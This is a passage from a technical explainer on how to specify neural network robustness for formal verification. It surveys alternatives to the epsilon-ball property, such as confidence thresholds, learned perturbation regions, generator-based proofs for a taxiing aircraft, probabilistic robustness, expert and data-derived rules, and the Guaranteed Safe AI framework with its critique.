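These are good reasons to distrust any single number for an LLM's robustness. They don't show that LLMs are becoming less safe, since a model can improve in ways that are hard to measure. The argument about evaluation is the most convincing, because it applies even to a defence that works.

The same paper gives many of the reasons to keep studying small formal problems. Rando and colleagues describe the epsilon-ball as a necessary but insufficient condition that let researchers compare methods. Its rules were clear enough that one counterexample could refute a claim, and researchers could test a defence with attacks designed against it. They also point out that robustness inside the ball remains largely unsolved after a decade, even though the problem is precisely defined, which leaves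 little reason to expect faster progress on a vaguer and harder one.

Work on a small problem can fail to make real systems safer, as the limited transfer between kinds of attack shows. It is more likely to be useful if the problem is a failure that would matter in practice. For example, an operator could require that no single typing error lets a dangerous question past a filter. Checking a 100-letter question takes about 500 runs of the filter, and one failure shows that the filter needs work. Someone could still get past a filter that passes this check by rewriting the whole question.

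## Can a better specification be written?

Checking a filter against typing errors works because its operator can list the changes that matter. For most inputs nobody has such a list, so researchers have proposed other replacements for the epsilon-ball property. These change the formula, redraw the region, describe a physical situation instead of pixels, or model the world around an AI system. Each requires people to trust something that the original property did not depend on.

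### Changing the formula

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four versions of the formula. Write s(x) for the list of scores or probabilities that the network computes for x. For every x′ in the ball, the versions require the following:

- Classification robustness: the correct label has the highest score at x′.
- Strong classification robustness: the probability of the correct label at x′ is above a threshold, η.
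- Standard robustness: ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ δ, so the scores may change only by a fixed amount.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖, so a smaller change to the input must cause a smaller change to the scores.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = L × ε. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, since no other label can then have a higher probability. Neither of the two properties about scores (Lipschitz and standard robustness) implies either of the two about labels, and neither property about labels implies either one about scores.

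Suppose a network gives an untidy 7 a probability of 51%. A small change to the image that lowers this to 49% flips the label to 9, while one that raises it to 91% leaves the label the same. With δ set at 10 percentage points, the first change satisfies standard robustness because the output moves by only 2 points, and the second violates it because the output moves by 40. Classification robustness gives the opposite results. Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification versions because their requirements are inconsistent near a true border between classes.

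Whether that advice is right depends on what the rest of the system receives. If a car's planning software receives only the label, a drop in the score for "stop" from 51% to 49% can change the label to "go". Standard robustness guarantees that the label stays the same only where the winning score leads by more than 2δ.

The difference appeared when the researchers trained small networks on pictures of clothing and checked them with Marabou at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. For a network trained towards Lipschitz robustness, the verifier proved standard robustness at all 200 test images, classification robustness at 34% of them, and Lipschitz robustness at none. The settings partly explain the last result, because the Lipschitz version allowed the scores to change by at most 10 × 0.1 = 1, while the standard version allowed a change of 10.

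*Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025) presents a small language in which engineers can write such variants. A formula may compare weighted sums of the scores and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The verifier needs no changes, because extra layers at the end of the network evaluate the formula. For example, A and B are both at most zero exactly when ReLU(A) + ReLU(B) is zero.

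One variant, relaxed robustness, ignores wrong labels in which the network has little confidence:

for all x′ in the ball: x′ has the same label as x, or the confidence at x′ is below τ.

Verifiers handle confidence badly, so the method instead uses the lead of the highest score over the second highest. For a confidence threshold of 80%, the critical lead is −ln(100/80 − 1), or about 1.39. Any input with a smaller lead has a confidence below 80%, so the proofs are sound. But an input with a larger lead can also have a confidence below 80%, because the other labels take some of the probability. With ten labels, a reported counterexample could have a confidence as low as 31%.

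Another variant lets engineers specify which label confusions don't matter, which addresses the objection that the usual property treats every change of label as equally bad. On the benchmarks used to compare the two, the verifier found counterexamples in 11.4% of cases, down from 15.7% with the usual property. It also completed proofs in fewer cases, 59.0% instead of 71.7%, because it ran out of time more than twice as often.

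Relaxed robustness is useful only if the network's confidence is meaningful. Suppose a two-label network gives a wrong answer with a lead of 4, and so a confidence of 98%. Dividing all its scores by ten changes none of its labels but reduces the lead to 0.4 and the confidence to 60%. The same mistake then falls below the 80% threshold, and the network may pass even though it is no safer.

### Changing the region

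Another approach still requires a constant label but replaces the epsilon-ball with a region defined by a different distance. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) measure the distance between two images by how much a neural network's internal activations differ between them. This distance matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do. The researchers trained classifiers on the worst images an attack could find within a fixed distance of the originals. Against a combination of five attacks not used in training, these classifiers were more than twice as accurate as the next best.

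That is evidence of wider protection than an ordinary ball gives, but the evidence comes from attacks, not proofs. The network that measures distance can also be wrong, and an attacker could look for a visible change to which it assigns a tiny distance. Building a distance measure without such errors would be as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the region from examples, such as photographs of one scene under different lights. A generator, g, takes an image and a short list of numbers, z, and produces an altered image. The region around x is then

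all images g(x, z) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

The ball is now in the space of z, where one number might control the direction of the light. Attacks can search that space, and randomized smoothing can certify a radius in it. This new ball includes large pixel changes that an ordinary ball excludes, but only changes that resemble those in the training pairs. For example, a generator trained on lamps in a room may never produce low sun on a wet road.

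In *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen give each input value its own range, which can cover a larger region than a ball. For the two-input classifier with the score 3a − 2b − 0.5, the largest L-infinity ball around (0.6, 0.4) has a radius of 0.1 and an area of 0.04. But raising a or lowering b only increases the score, so if both inputs run from 0 to 1, the label also holds wherever a is above 0.5 and b is below 0.5, an area of 0.25.

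Their program, MaRVeL, finds such boxes for real networks. It starts with a box containing only the image, then uses a verifier to find the points in the current box where the correct label's lead is smallest. It uses the gradients at those points to decide which ranges to widen. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program returns to the last proved box and stops widening the ranges responsible. On fully connected networks, its ranges were about five times as wide on average as those from earlier methods, and each image took an average of 34 minutes.

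These boxes describe a network's actual behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct. If a classifier ignores a pixel, the box lets that pixel take any value, even if the pixel matters to the true label. For the sphere classifier that ignored ten of its 500 coordinates, a box could extend along those ten until it crossed from one sphere to the other. On some networks, MaRVeL found the widest ranges on pixels of the digit or garment itself. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen see this as a better view of robustness, but it could also be a sign of invariance errors. Like neural activation patterns, the boxes are therefore more useful for diagnosing a network than for specifying how it should behave.

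### Describing the runway instead of the pixels

Nobody can write limits on pixels that describe every picture of a runway, but an aircraft's position on it takes only a few numbers. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used this to check a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from a camera on its wing. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) They proceeded in four steps:

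1. They took 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, shrank each to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and trained a generator to produce similar ones. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two latent variables, which stand for other differences between pictures.
2. They connected the generator to the steering network, so that the combined network turns four numbers into a steering angle.
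3. They divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed bounds on the steering angle for each cell, over all permitted values of the latent variables.
4. They used the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this step.

The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second. If it starts on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees, the analysis guarantees that it will be near the centre line within 16 seconds and stay there. The guarantee does not cover some starting points near the edge. An aircraft one metre from the edge and pointing 30 degrees outwards would leave the runway in 0.4 seconds unless it turned.

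This proof covers every position in a continuous range and the feedback between steering and camera, neither of which a set of epsilon-balls covers. But it holds only for images that the generator can make, so Katz and colleagues measured how far each training picture was from the nearest generated one. That test can expose a generator that leaves out the centre-line markings, as one of theirs did, but because all the pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway, it can't show what happens in rain or at dusk.

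The researchers also replaced their first generator with a simpler one that the verifier could handle. They narrowed the permitted range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because images at the extremes contained artefacts. Both decisions are reasonable, but they changed which images the guarantee covers.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) made the analysis less conservative by treating several control steps as one large network. For the taxiing aircraft, this reduced the final set of reachable cells from 661 to 240. The paper also studied a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, with the range of distances and speeds divided into 10,000 cells. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 of these cells. Analysing three steps at once, the verifier proved 2,669 cells safe and left the remaining 3,868 undecided.

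Much of that uncertainty comes from rounding outwards to whole cells. The controller acts 20 times a second, so a car at 10 metres per second moves 0.5 metres between decisions. Cells are 0.6 metres wide, so rounding can add more distance than the car has travelled. When the controller acted only five times a second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, but simulations found 4.4% more unsafe cells. A developer who makes a system easier to verify could therefore also make it more dangerous.

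Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. Someone could try to verify the generator too. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the two distances roughly agree. A proof would show that the two networks are consistent, but both could be wrong about real photographs.

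### Allowing rare failures

Probabilistic robustness tolerates failures, provided that they are rare enough. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed an early version for systems that nobody is attacking. It considers pairs of inputs drawn at random from those expected in use, and requires that

the probability that ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ k × ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, is at least 1 − q.

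Here r sets how close the two inputs must be, k limits how fast the scores may change, and q is the tolerated failure rate. To check the requirement, a program would analyse two copies of the network side by side and find a region containing all the input pairs that might violate it. It would then sample mainly from that region and correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Mangal and colleagues report no experiments.

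Their version needs a distribution of inputs, which is usually unknown. They suggest using a standard distribution instead, but the result then describes artificial inputs rather than real ones. For images, the probability would also depend on pairs that hardly ever occur, because two photographs taken separately are almost never as close as the definition requires.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, avoid this by starting from a given input and choosing the changes at random. The classifier passes at x if

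the share of changes inside the ball that cause a wrong label is at most ρ.

When ρ is zero, this is almost the worst-case requirement, and raising ρ relaxes it. Random sampling is enough to check it. If 299 random changes cause no failure, the failure rate at that input is below 1% with 95% confidence.

The requirement is so much weaker that fragile networks can pass it. When Casadio and colleagues tried random changes inside the ball, standard robustness held in 100% of cases and strong classification robustness in more than 98%. Yet the verifier could prove robustness for no more than 1.5% of images on smaller networks with ordinary training.

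Probabilistic robustness suits sensor noise better than attacks, if the random changes resemble the real noise. The tolerated failure rate must fit the system. At a failure rate of 1%, a classifier that labels 20 images a second from a car's camera would produce a wrong label every five seconds on average. That may be harmless if the car combines many images before acting, but not if one wrong label triggers emergency braking.

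### Rules from experts and rules from data

Experts can often state how an output should respond to an input even when they can't state the right output. Monotonicity is a common rule of this kind:

for all x and x′: if x′ differs from x only by a larger value of one chosen input, the output at x′ is at least as large as at x.

A verifier can check this with two copies of the network, over a whole range of inputs or near a chosen one. The aerospace company Collins supplied the annual verification competition with networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Kaulen and colleagues report that the Collins benchmark includes stability under changes of 5% to 40% in some inputs, monotonicity under shifts of 5% to 20%, and if-then rules that require the prediction to lie in a given range in a given situation. Only the if-then rules exclude a network that always gives the same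 prediction.

Such rules are only as good as the expert's understanding, and they may cover few cases. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates rules from data instead. It trains a decision tree, which splits the inputs into boxes through a series of tests, such as whether the second value is above 0.3. It then writes a rule for each box, which requires any input in the box to get the label, or a number in the range, that is typical of the examples there.

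The generated rules were compared with hand-written ones for predicting a mobile network's upload speed from the last four readings. The hand-written rules continue a trend, so readings in bands 0, 2, 4 and 6 should be followed by one in band 8. They applied to about 41% of the test data and were right 89.6% of the time. The generated rules applied to almost all the data but were right only 71.9% of the time. A much simpler method, which divided the inputs into a regular grid, applied to almost as much of the data and was right 77.6% of the time.

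A rule that is often wrong makes a poor specification, because a perfect network would violate it. The problem was worse on a task with 4,096 inputs, identifying which beam a radio transmitter was using. The generated rules for that task were right 43.2% of the time, yet all passed the program's statistical accuracy check.

This is possible because the definition of accuracy counts every input outside a rule's box as a success for that rule. Suppose there are 50,000 examples and a box contains 50 of them, all with labels that contradict the rule. The rule is wrong every time it applies, but its measured accuracy is 49,950 ÷ 50,000, or 99.9%. With that many examples, the statistically guaranteed accuracy is only 0.55 percentage points lower. The guarantee also assumes that the rule doesn't depend on the data, but the program derives each rule from the same data it uses to measure the rule's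 accuracy.

Generated rules can still help engineers find faults. When Jin and colleagues checked a small network that predicts upload speed against their generated rules, the verifier found a case in which the readings rose steadily but the network predicted a sharp fall. An engineer can see that this is suspicious without trusting the rule that exposed it. However, a generated rule used as a requirement that a network must pass carries over any bias in the data, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may become invalid when conditions change.

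### Guaranteed safe AI

The broadest proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. They include Christian Szegedy, who helped to discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, one of the designers of Reluplex. The framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
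- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Local robustness has no world model, and its specification concerns only a label. The taxiing study is a small example of the full framework. The generator and the equations of motion form the world model, the requirement to stay on the runway is the specification, and the reachability analysis is the verifier. Dalrymple and his co-authors hope to extend this kind of argument to much more capable systems and to effects across society, but their paper sets out a research programme and the method is not finished.

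Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as its mathematical model matches reality. Engineers know the equations that govern a taxiing aircraft, but nobody has comparable equations for a human body, an economy or a person influenced by a persuasive chatbot, and nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail to use them. Better theorem provers wouldn't answer this objection, because they speed up the proof without improving the model of the world.

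The framework's world models can include uncertainty, for instance by permitting many possible outcomes instead of predicting one. If the model permits everything that could really happen, its remaining inaccuracies don't invalidate the proof. But permitting more outcomes makes the property harder to prove and can make it false. The braking study left more than a third of its cells undecided, even though it modeled only one lead vehicle, with two physical variables and four latent ones.

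A narrower specification can sometimes avoid the need for a difficult model. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can never produce a dangerous virus would require a model of how any sequence might affect a human body. Engineers need to model only the machine and its software to prove that it prints only sequences approved by a screening service. This narrower proof would be valuable because it would rule out a whole class of break-ins and programming errors. The people who decide what the service approves would still have to judge the biology, and they could make mistakes.

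Dickson's objection is therefore convincing against the claim that proofs could guarantee safety from every serious threat. It is much weaker against proofs about machines that engineers already model well, or proofs that a system follows narrow rules about what it may do.

### When is it worth moving the gap?

Each of these proposals leaves a claim unproved. The table lists each claim and a way to find out if it is wrong.

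| Proposal | What people must trust | How they could find an error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence thresholds | High confidence means that a mistake is unlikely | Compare confidence with error rates on new labelled inputs |
| Perceptual or learned regions | Every image in the region keeps its true label | Ask people to label images from the region |
| Generated camera images | The generator covers what the camera will see | Take pictures in new conditions and look for ones it can't reproduce |
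| Probabilistic robustness | The random changes resemble real ones | Record the changes that occur in use |
| Expert rules | The rule has no exceptions | Search past records for exceptions |
| Rules from data | The data represent future inputs | Test each rule on later data, counting only the inputs it covers |
| World models | The model permits everything that could happen | Look for events that the model rules out |

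The proposals do more than relocate the problem. The taxiing proof removes two of the original gaps, unchecked positions and missing feedback, for any runway that the model describes correctly. A proof of monotonicity over a whole range of inputs leaves no unchecked points in that range. The remaining question is whether the model or the rule is true.

Moving the gap is worthwhile when the new assumption is easier to test than the old one. An airport can photograph its runway in fog and compare the photographs with the generator's images, but nobody can tell by inspecting an epsilon-ball whether it contains the images that fog will produce. Moving the gap helps much less when the new assumption comes from the network under test, as MaRVeL's boxes do, because an error in the network then becomes part of its own specification.

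It also helps if the system can detect a broken assumption while running. A taxiing aircraft could compare each camera image with the nearest image its generator can make, and stop if they differ too much. The check would sometimes stop the aircraft for a harmless shadow, and it might miss a dangerous image that is close to one the generator can make. But stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, so even an imperfect check would make the proof more useful.
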